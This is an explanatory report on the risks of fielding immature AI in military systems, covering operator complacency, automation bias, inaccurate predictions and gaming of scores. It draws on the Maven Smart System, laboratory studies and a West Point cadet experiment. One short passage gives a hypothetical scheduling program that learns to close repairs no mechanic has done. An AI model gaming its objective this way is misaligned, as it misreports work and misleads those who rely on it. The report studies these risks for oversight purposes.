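# Risks of fielding immature AI in military systems: operator complacency, inaccurate predictions and gaming by users

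## What does it mean to field military AI before it is ready?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, match weapons to targets, answer questions about intelligence reports and assess their own personnel. Fielding such a system means giving it to units for real work rather than trials. The system is immature if nobody has shown how well it does that work in the conditions where units will use it and with the people who will operate it. An immature system may turn out to be excellent, but neither its buyers nor the soldiers who rely on it know yet whether it is.

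Maaike Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote the article *AI & Military Procurement* (2020) for officials who buy equipment for armed forces. Verbruggen argued that fielding AI too early could make soldiers complacent, give them inaccurate predictions, and lead the people the software assesses to game it.

Verbruggen's example of complacency was the AI-based lie detector, which the European Union was then developing for border control. Software that detects emotions rests on an older psychological theory that people everywhere express six basic emotions in similar ways. She pointed to a large meta-study which found that expressions vary between cultures, people and situations. Travellers could be wrongly refused entry or detained because of the resulting mistakes. Border guards are also at risk, because a guard who believes that the detector works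 will look less closely at travellers and may miss a real threat.

Her example of inaccurate prediction is a US experiment that used AI to assess whether candidates would suit Marine Corps special operations. Nobody can measure suitability directly, so a model has to rely on measurable proxies, which can be badly misleading. One piece of civilian recruitment software identified being named Jared and having played lacrosse as the key indicators of job performance. These probably stood in for gender and social background. Military software could reject strong candidates on similar grounds.

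The third example was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a US Army headset that trains soldiers in augmented and virtual reality. It tracks their eye movements, hand movements and voice, partly to find individual weaknesses. Soldiers who know what the headset records could learn to do what scores well, whether or not it helps in combat.

Verbruggen was forecasting these problems, since the systems she described were experiments or development projects and most of the failures she cited came from civilian life. Her division is still useful because it identifies where each problem arises: complacency in the person supervising the machine, inaccuracy in the model, and gaming in the person the model scores.

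### Readiness depends on the task, the setting and the users

Verbruggen sorted AI mainly by task. She held that it does well at classification, less well at judgements people disagree on, such as what counts as hate speech, and worst at predicting social outcomes. She placed image recognition among the techniques that already worked. That was a fair summary in 2020, but image recognition also shows why the task alone does not determine whether a system is ready.

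Developers might train a classifier, a model that sorts images into categories such as tank, truck and artillery piece, on thousands of clear pictures from a desert. It does well when they test it on other pictures from the same desert. It has learned whatever happened to separate the categories in those pictures, such as a dark outline on pale ground, a sharp shadow or visible tracks. An army then uses the classifier in a northern winter, where snow covers the turret and tracks, cloud removes the shadow, and falling flakes break up the outline. The software and its nominal task are unchanged, but the desert test is no longer a good guide to how often the classifier will be right. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use.

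Experiments with military vehicles support the example. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports tests of models based on CLIP, which links images with text, on 18 classes of vehicle behind five kinds of simulated obstruction. Scattered obstructions such as snow and rain reduced performance significantly more than a solid obstruction did. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a CLIP model on vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, and the researchers attributed the differences to video quality. They had not trained the model for this task because they wanted a classifier whose errors they could study, so the figures do not describe a fielded system. Still, a buyer who had seen results from only the first and third videos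 would have expected more than 80% in the second.

The Pentagon has had the same problem in operations. Models from Project Maven, its flagship AI programme, were much less successful in the Philippines than in Afghanistan and performed poorly in Ukrainian snow, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

Readiness also depends on who uses the system. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published a framework for decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions for a person to accept or reject. CSET advises commanders to consider the system's scope, its data, and the human and machine as a single team. An analyst who knows that a classifier misses snow-covered vehicles can search for them by eye, but a newcomer using the same software may not know to look.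 Owen Daniels of CSET says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members need to understand a system's limits and recognise when not to delegate a decision to it.

Whether a system is ready depends on what it is used for, where, and by whom. Immaturity is also hard to see. Verbruggen observed that it is much less obvious whether a predictive program works than whether a tank does. A classifier given inputs it can't handle still produces labels in the usual format.

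### The basic terms

Suppose a decision-support system scans a drone's video and draws a box around every vehicle it classifies as a missile launcher. An analyst then confirms or deletes each box.

Automation complacency occurs when a person monitors an automated system less closely because they assume it is working. For example, after some quiet weeks, an analyst stops scanning the parts of the picture that the system has not marked with a box. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, the analyst looks at a boxed vehicle and thinks it might be a water tanker, but confirms it as a launcher because the system labelled it one.

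Complacency can lead to two kinds of mistake, because the analyst has stopped looking. An error of omission is a failure to notice or act because the machine raised no alert, as when an analyst misses a launcher that has no box around it. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms the water tanker as a target.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. This can do just as much harm. *Point, click, destroy* recounts an incident in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. An analyst who ignored that detection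 out of general distrust would be making a serious mistake.

Operators sometimes reject a tool for good reason rather than out of aversion. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, describes how Maven fielded its first algorithms in Somalia in 2017, in time for a Pentagon deadline. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. Their decision was reasonable given what they had seen, and they later found uses for improved versions.

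Gaming means changing one's behaviour to get a better score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Verbruggen contrasted students who work for better grades before applying to college with borrowers who open several credit lines to raise their credit scores. Both groups respond to how an institution scores them, but only the students become better at anything. Theorists call the study of such responses strategic classification. The "users" who game a system are therefore often the people it assesses, not the officer who reads the result. A targeting analyst can be both operator and subject of assessment, since he operates a system and his commanders may rate him on how he does it.

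AI researchers also use "gaming" to describe an AI system exploiting the objective its developers gave it. For example, a scheduling program that earns points for every repair it closes on time might learn to close repairs that no mechanic has done. Verbruggen's third risk is instead that people will game the AI, as mechanics would if they learned which entries the program accepts as a finished repair and typed them without doing the work. The two problems are separate subjects with separate literatures.

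### The Maven Smart System

Much of the recent evidence on military AI concerns one American platform, the Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. The data-analytics company Palantir is the platform's main builder, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, as CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* records.

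*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a platform that gathers feeds from satellites, drones, radar, signals intelligence and documents, and shows them on a single map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, some from other parts of Project Maven, search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts can check the labels. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and the platform proposes aircraft or other assets to strike it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

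Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also let users question the platform in ordinary language and ask for possible courses of action. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can have it list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, and that after an attack it can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. The AI company Anthropic supplied the language model, Claude, until a dispute over the terms of use led the Pentagon to order its removal in 2026. Replacing the model also affects readiness, because tests of the platform with one model do not show how it behaves with another.

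CSIS relied partly on Palantir's unpublished documents and on official demonstrations. These show how the platform should work in capable hands, but they are weaker evidence of how crews use it late in a long shift. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). By that description, the Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, and its safety depends heavily on what the approving human does.

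The number of people using Maven has grown fast, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At least half of the September users were therefore new that year, and the results that experienced crews got with the system in earlier exercises do not automatically hold for them. Between January and September, Maven also helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the American air campaign against Iran, by the Pentagon's account. Allies are buying the system too. NATO acquired its own version in 2025, and Poland has signed a contract, as *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported in November 2026.

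### Other military AI in 2026

Maven is one of many uses of AI at the Pentagon. Officials in the Pentagon's AI office reported 378 AI use cases across the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, so the figure does not measure how many finished systems units have.

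Much of the best-known work is in perception, which includes automatic target recognition and the analysis of surveillance imagery. Planning and command platforms, such as the Maven Smart System, build on it. The auditors also examined cases of agentic AI, software that carries out a chain of steps towards a goal with little prompting. Some weapons also have AI on board. *Point, click, destroy* describes two that can find and attack targets on their own, an exploding drone called Goalkeeper and an explosives-laden jet ski called Whiplash. Personnel management tools attract less attention, but gaming is most likely there because the people being assessed have careers at stake and time to learn what the software rewards. Besides the headset, Verbruggen mentioned a US project to predict which employees might betray their trust and violate their security clearance.

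GAO surveyed the officials in charge of ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects cannot represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter, because a system that is ready in one season or theatre may not be ready in the next, and nobody would find out without monitoring.

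### How the three failures feed one another

A wrong prediction does its harm when nobody catches it. Let $e$ be the share of a system's recommendations that are wrong, and $c$ the share of wrong ones that human reviewers catch. Out of $N$ recommendations, the number of wrong ones that get through is

$$N \times e \times (1 - c).$$

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Ten wrong recommendations get through. If the system moves from desert to snow and its error rate rises to 20%, 40 get through. If it stays in the desert but the reviewers grow complacent and catch only 20% of the errors, 40 also get through. If both happen, 160 get through, sixteen times the original number.

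The two changes are also likely to happen together, because reviewers form their habits while the system is doing well and keep them when conditions change.

Gaming affects $e$. Suppose a training headset scores soldiers on how steady their gaze is, because soldiers with a steady gaze tend to shoot well. Once soldiers find this out, some practise holding a steady gaze. Their scores rise without any improvement in their shooting, and the model gets worse at predicting who will shoot well. This is also a distribution shift, but the people being assessed cause it.

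Operators can game the measures used to rate their work, and they may check the AI's output less carefully as a result. If commanders rate a targeting cell by how many detections it processes in an hour, the quickest way to a good rating is to approve them without much study. Kraus relates that one officer who worked with Maven described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections may all have been correct and obvious, so the officer was not necessarily careless. But a log of acceptances looks the same whether the officer studied every image or none of them. Developers who treat those acceptances as confirmed labels would overestimate the model's accuracy and might train the next version on its mistakes.

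## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Checking a machine's work takes time and attention, and when the machine is good, most checks find nothing. People learn from this experience to check less, which is often sensible. But the experience can mislead them, because when they don't check, a wrong output seems the same to them as a correct one.

### What one more check is worth

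The analyst described earlier confirms or deletes the boxes that software draws around suspected missile launchers. To check a box properly, he has to zoom in, compare the image with older ones of the same place and perhaps consult another sensor. Human attention is limited, so he can't watch the rest of the feed or deal with the next box while he does this.

Let $e$ be the probability that an output is wrong, $d$ the probability that a check would reveal the mistake, $L$ the loss that catching it would prevent, and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking pays when

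$$e \times d \times L > k.$$

The analyst doesn't know $e$, so he has to estimate it from the outputs he has seen. He can use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which assumes that every error rate is equally likely at the start. Under this rule, after $n$ correct outputs in a row, the probability that the next one is wrong is $1/(n+2)$. That is 50% before the first output, about 8% after ten and just under 1% after a hundred.

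Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and finds 80% of mistakes, and each mistake caught saves an hour. Checking then saves as much time as it takes when one output in 96 is wrong, and the analyst's estimate of the error rate falls to that level after 94 correct outputs. From then on, he expects each check to take more time than it saves. Analysts don't actually do this calculation, but it describes their incentive to stop checking.

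That calculation fails if a missed mistake leads to a strike on a water tanker and its crew. The loss is then far greater than an hour's work, so checking is worthwhile at much lower error rates. But the analyst spends his own time on every check, while the loss falls mostly on other people. His estimate of the error rate $e$ also becomes unreliable once he starts skipping checks, because he counts the outputs he never examined as correct. The estimate then keeps falling without any new evidence.

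Loss of practice makes checks less useful. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave a person to monitor the result and take over when it fails. Taking over is often the hardest part of the job, and a person who no longer does the work by hand loses the skill it requires. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the same danger in medicine, where clinicians can also lose track of what the automation does and doesn't handle. This loss of skill lowers $d$ in the formula. An analyst who hasn't identified a launcher unaided for a year is less likely to see that a label is wrong, so he has even less reason to look.

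People also check less when they think somebody or something else is responsible. Suppose an analyst, a supervisor and a commander must each approve a target, and each would catch half of the errors if they examined the evidence independently. Only 12.5% of errors would get past all three. If the supervisor and commander trust the analyst's approval instead of checking, 50% would get through, although the record would still show three approvals. People can rely on a machine's output in the same way. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians may transfer responsibility to a system, and reports that the effect is strongest when the system classes a case as normal.

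Whole organisations can stop checking a machine they trust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials trusted the system's records despite substantial evidence that the records were wrong, and so accepted the unlikely conclusion that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

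### The laboratory evidence

The founding experiments came from aviation psychology. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one.

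When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was steady or changing. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competition for attention. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. The 1993 results suggest that twenty minutes of steady reliability is enough to make monitoring worse. They don't prove that people watch a 99% accurate machine less closely than a 90% accurate one, because the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability.

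In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied how people respond when a computer misses an event or gives bad advice. Everyone in their simulated flight task had the same instruments, and some participants also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that announced events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, people who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people with only the instruments. Besides these errors of omission, participants with the computer made errors of commission, following recommendations that contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

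*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, recounts that Skitka and her colleagues thought automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or to process all the information they have. That explanation applies even to operators who aren't busy, and later evidence supports it. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias in people who had only one task. That task was typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and typically hard to verify.

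Checking a machine's output is hard when it means gathering many pieces of information and holding them in mind together. A pilot can check a fuel warning by glancing at a gauge, but a doctor checking a drug warning may need to look up how two medicines interact, how well the patient's kidneys work and what else the patient takes. The analyst with a doubtful vehicle is in a position more like the doctor's. The simulator participants could probably check the routine's work quickly, which may explain why they did so well when they only had to monitor.

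Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi examined checking in an experiment on electronic prescribing. Participants checked less when software assisted them, and when the software was wrong, less checking went with more prescribing errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the experiment, describes errors of both omission and commission. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made these errors more common. A further analysis found that participants who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who made no errors, so overload can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have put in less effort because the software was there.

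Decision support can still do more good than harm. Correct alerts in the prescribing experiment sharply reduced errors. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and noted that most research finds people perform better overall with decision support. In their pooled analysis, however, wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Whether people should have the system depends on how often it is wrong and how badly they perform when it is.

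### When a more accurate machine lets more errors through

Under the earlier formula for errors that get through, $N \times e \times (1 - c)$, halving a system's error rate $e$ halves the number of errors that reach the field only if reviewers catch the same share $c$ as before.

Suppose analysts review 10,000 labelled images a month. Their old classifier is wrong 4% of the time, and because they know it's unreliable, they catch 80% of its mistakes. The army replaces it with one that is wrong 2% of the time. The analysts relax and catch only 30% of the new classifier's mistakes. The first two rows of the table show the result, and the other two show what happens if the analysts stay more alert or the classifier improves further.

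| Error rate | Share caught | Errors made | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 400 | 80 |
| 2% | 30% | 200 | 140 |
| 2% | 70% | 200 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 50 | 35 |

The better classifier makes half as many mistakes, yet 140 get past the analysts instead of 80. If the analysts' catch rate fell only to 70%, 60 would get through. The number would also be below 80 if they caught just 30% but the classifier's error rate were 0.5%.

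Write $e_1$ and $c_1$ for the old error rate and share caught, and $e_2$ and $c_2$ for the new ones. The new arrangement misses fewer errors when

$$\frac{e_2}{e_1} < \frac{1 - c_1}{1 - c_2}.$$

The error rate has to fall by a larger factor than the missed share rises. In the example, the missed share rises from 20% to 70%, a factor of 3.5, so the error rate must fall from 4% to below about 1.14%. An error rate of 2% isn't low enough unless the analysts catch more than 60% of the mistakes.

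This calculation treats all errors alike, but better models may eliminate the obvious mistakes first. The remaining errors would then be harder to spot, and reviewers would catch a smaller share of them even if they were as diligent as before. The calculation also omits the times when suspicious analysts overrule a machine that was right, which they sometimes do, but less often once they trust it. A full comparison would count those mistakes and the hours that the analysts save. The catch rates in the table are illustrative, and few organisations could supply their own, because logs usually don't record the errors that reviewers miss.

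### Drivers and clinicians

Driver-assistance systems put ordinary people in the position of the simulator participants. The car steers and brakes, and the driver has to watch the road in case the system fails. Kahn and her colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He was busy with emails and calls, which he acknowledged was not a recommended use.

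The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened weeks later, when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, examined nearly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role, and concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not keep drivers engaged enough. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended access for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The regulator opened a new investigation in April 2024 that covered the update.

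These numbers don't include crash rates per mile with and without Autopilot, so we can't tell from them whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes. They are still good evidence that telling people to supervise a machine, and even sounding alarms at them, doesn't ensure that they do it. Kahn and her colleagues also cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to systems that might be less capable. Soldiers who move from a well-tested tool to a new one could do the same.

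Clinicians are a harder test of the theory because they have years of training in the task the machine assists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the very experienced only 46%. The radiologists were reading a test set, and might have been more careful if their answers had affected patients.

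Results from clinical practice are less extreme. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. A quarter is a lot for an error that a trained reader can find in the trace.

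People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. Testing a system's accuracy with fresh, undistracted reviewers would miss all of these conditions.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for its answer, reply to objections and sound confident. This could help people judge the advice, since they can examine the reasoning, or it could lead them to accept a wrong answer.

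Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how far to trust such advice. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a given answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's own answer, so that the researchers could measure how much participants still trusted it.

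In the first experiment, 123 participants learned the right answer after each conversation with the model. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about. The model changed the answers of 95% of participants if its four earlier answers had all been right, and 61% if they had all been wrong. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 128 people who were not told the right answers, the model's record made almost no difference, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

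The third experiment, with 420 participants, was tougher. The model argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which each participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

| Participants who conversed with the model | Abandoned a correct answer after four right answers from the model | Abandoned a correct answer after four wrong answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
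| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. The top row is a small-scale version of complacency. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser, but four confirmed successes made them much more willing to give up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. The model persuaded 42% of participants when it could argue for its answer in conversation, but only 17% when they saw a single line stating the answer.

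The model in these experiments was used to persuade people and was often wrong by design, so it is a poor stand-in for a tool that errs by accident. The questions also had only two possible answers. The percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to military work. The difference between people with and without feedback is more useful, because it appeared across the first two experiments and again when the researchers assigned feedback at random in the third.

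Over-reliance can also make people less willing to say they don't know. An analyst who can't identify a vehicle should say so and ask for another look. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

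Money helped a little. When participants won ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before each question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same terms. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does on a screen that labels every object. Answering film trivia for ten cents is very different from making a targeting decision, and the researchers deliberately chose questions the AI did poorly on. They measured how people respond when a confident answer is available but wrong, and didn't estimate how often that occurs.

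In three experiments, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) had 1,372 participants solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that incentives to be accurate raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Shaw and Nave found that participants followed the AI most if they trusted AI more, or scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of hard thinking.

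*The AI Mind Trick*, in Brian's Newsletter, reports that in the same experiments correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. If those effects hold regardless of how often the advice is right, an AI that is right more than three-eighths of the time would improve average accuracy. Following its advice would be a reasonable policy for puzzles, where all mistakes are equally serious, but a much worse one where a rare mistake kills people.

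Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. A 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a state-of-the-art language model for diagnosis.

Some experiments have found no special deference to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 605 people in the Netherlands the same prediction, labelled as the work of either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found that participants followed a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. But their human advisers wrote their own arguments,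 so participants may have followed the model more often because it argued better, not because they prefer machines. Either way, people accept a good deal of wrong advice, but it is disputed whether they would accept as much from a person.

### Why immature systems are a special case

Operators judge a system by the errors they notice. If the system is mature, they can also rely on tests that measured its error rate in conditions like their own, but they have little evidence about an immature system beyond the errors they notice.

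If a system's errors are obvious, operators quickly stop trusting it. Special operators in Somalia, for example, disconnected Maven's first algorithms. Their distrust protected them from a bad tool, but distrust can outlast the faults that caused it, because operators who have disconnected a system don't see it improve.

People can trust a system too much if its errors are plausible. A language model's wrong answer can have the same grammar, tone and level of detail as a right one. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Image classifiers' errors can be just as hard to notice. If a scan is unlike those it was trained on, a usually reliable model may confidently but wrongly predict that a tumour is unlikely to be malignant. *Artificial intelligence, bias and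 clinical safety* warns that a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives.

An operator's trust can depend on how noticeable a machine's errors are rather than how many it makes. For example, one classifier might be wrong on 5% of images, but always absurdly, as when it labels a cow as a tank. Another might be wrong on 10%, but with only one in ten of its mistakes obvious and the rest more plausible, such as labelling a water tanker as a launcher. After 100 images, an operator would have noticed five errors from the first classifier and one from the second. He would probably prefer the second, although it is wrong twice as often and he has missed nine of its mistakes.

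Feedback would correct an operator's impression of the machine, but it is often scarce in war. An analyst who confirms that a target is a launcher may never learn what the strike hit, or may learn it months later from someone else's investigation. Early updates could make the problem worse, because users complain about the mistakes they can see and developers are likely to fix those first. Complaints then fall faster than errors, and the system looks mature while its subtler faults remain.

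## Do trained soldiers over-trust machines?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, clinicians or members of the public. Soldiers might be less likely to over-trust machines, because they train for decisions with serious consequences and expect to depend on their equipment. They might also be more likely to, because fast battles reward quick decisions and armies teach people to follow procedures. The evidence on soldiers comes from an experiment with US Army cadets, a few surveys, and several closely investigated shootdowns.

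### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. In May 2025, the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, offering a few bonus points for taking part, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same experiment in 2022.

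Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first practiced on five pictures with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten more pictures, in which some of the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden.

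In eight of the nine conditions, participants received a recommendation after answering and could then keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and it was either right or wrong. Participants read that the source either had been through extensive testing and training or was still being tested and trained. In the ninth condition, participants read that their team couldn't reach them, and they received no recommendation and no chance to change their answer.

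The main results come from the five easier pictures, because participants could always work out the right answer to those from what they saw.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a predicted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

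The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background in AI and trust in it. Its 95% confidence intervals run from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. By either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as civilians. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

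Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it had supposedly been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it hadn't. It made little difference to them whether the source was an AI or a person. Civilians changed their answers about equally often in every condition. (The paper's descriptive statistics give overall rates of changing answers about twice as high as its main text does, so the comparison between conditions is safer to use than the exact percentages.)

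It is sensible to trust a source more if it really has been well tested. In the experiment, though, the sources described as tested were wrong as often as the others. A supplier could mislead officers who rely on such descriptions by exaggerating how much testing an immature system has had.

### What the percentages count

The first two rows of the table are easy to misread. There were 236 cadets with five easy pictures each, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so we would expect about

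$$236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

trials with AI advice. The paper reports 516, so its percentages seem to be shares of all these trials, whether the advice was right or wrong.

About half of the cadets' trials, or 258, should have had wrong advice. Cadets followed it 20 times, or about 8%. By the same calculation, civilians followed wrong advice in 143 of an expected 796 trials, or 18%. These rates are close to the model's predictions and are the right measure of how often a wrong recommendation misleads someone.

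The figure for rejecting correct advice has a more serious problem. The paper reports that cadets did this 229 times, which would be 89% of the roughly 258 trials where the advice was correct. That is hard to believe, because cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, so correct advice should usually have agreed with their first answer. The paper defines following advice as switching to match it, so it appears to count cadets as rejecting advice when they answered correctly, received correct advice and kept their answer.

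If so, we can learn little about algorithm aversion from the similar figures for cadets and civilians. The researchers also warn that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would include only participants who answered wrongly and then received correct advice.

Wrong advice could likewise mislead only participants whose first answer was right, because there were only two possible answers. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets scored 77% and civilians 52%, wrong advice overturned about 10% of cadets' correct answers and 35% of civilians'. These estimates are rough because the later pictures had time limits and hidden features, but they suggest that the real difference could be larger than the table shows.

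### Why the cadets may have done better

The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation than military training in the use of AI. The civilians identified 52% of the pictures correctly, and guessing would have given them about 50%. Many of them may not have understood the task or may not have been trying. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the civilians' willingness to change their answers wasn't necessarily over-trust. The cadets were much better at identifying the aircraft, so they had more reason to keep their answers.

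The groups still differ after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But the adjustment may be incomplete, because five pictures measure someone's skill only crudely.

The advice was also right only about half the time, which made it useless. A participant who ignored every recommendation would have shown no automation bias. Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians whether the adviser was an AI or a human, so they may simply have been more stubborn. To find out whether cadets can tell good advice from bad, researchers would need to give them advice that is usually right and see whether they notice when it is wrong.

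The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. The civilians took the survey three years earlier than the cadets, before chatbots became widespread. The researchers argue that the delay matters little because recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is reasonable for the identification task, but attitudes to a machine's advice could still have changed.

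The experiment also leaves out much of what makes supervision difficult. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, with no fatigue and nobody's life at stake. In the laboratory, complacency set in only after about 20 minutes. The experiment tested whether cadets follow a bad recommendation, but it couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants without a recommendation had no later chance to act.

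### Does knowing more about AI help?

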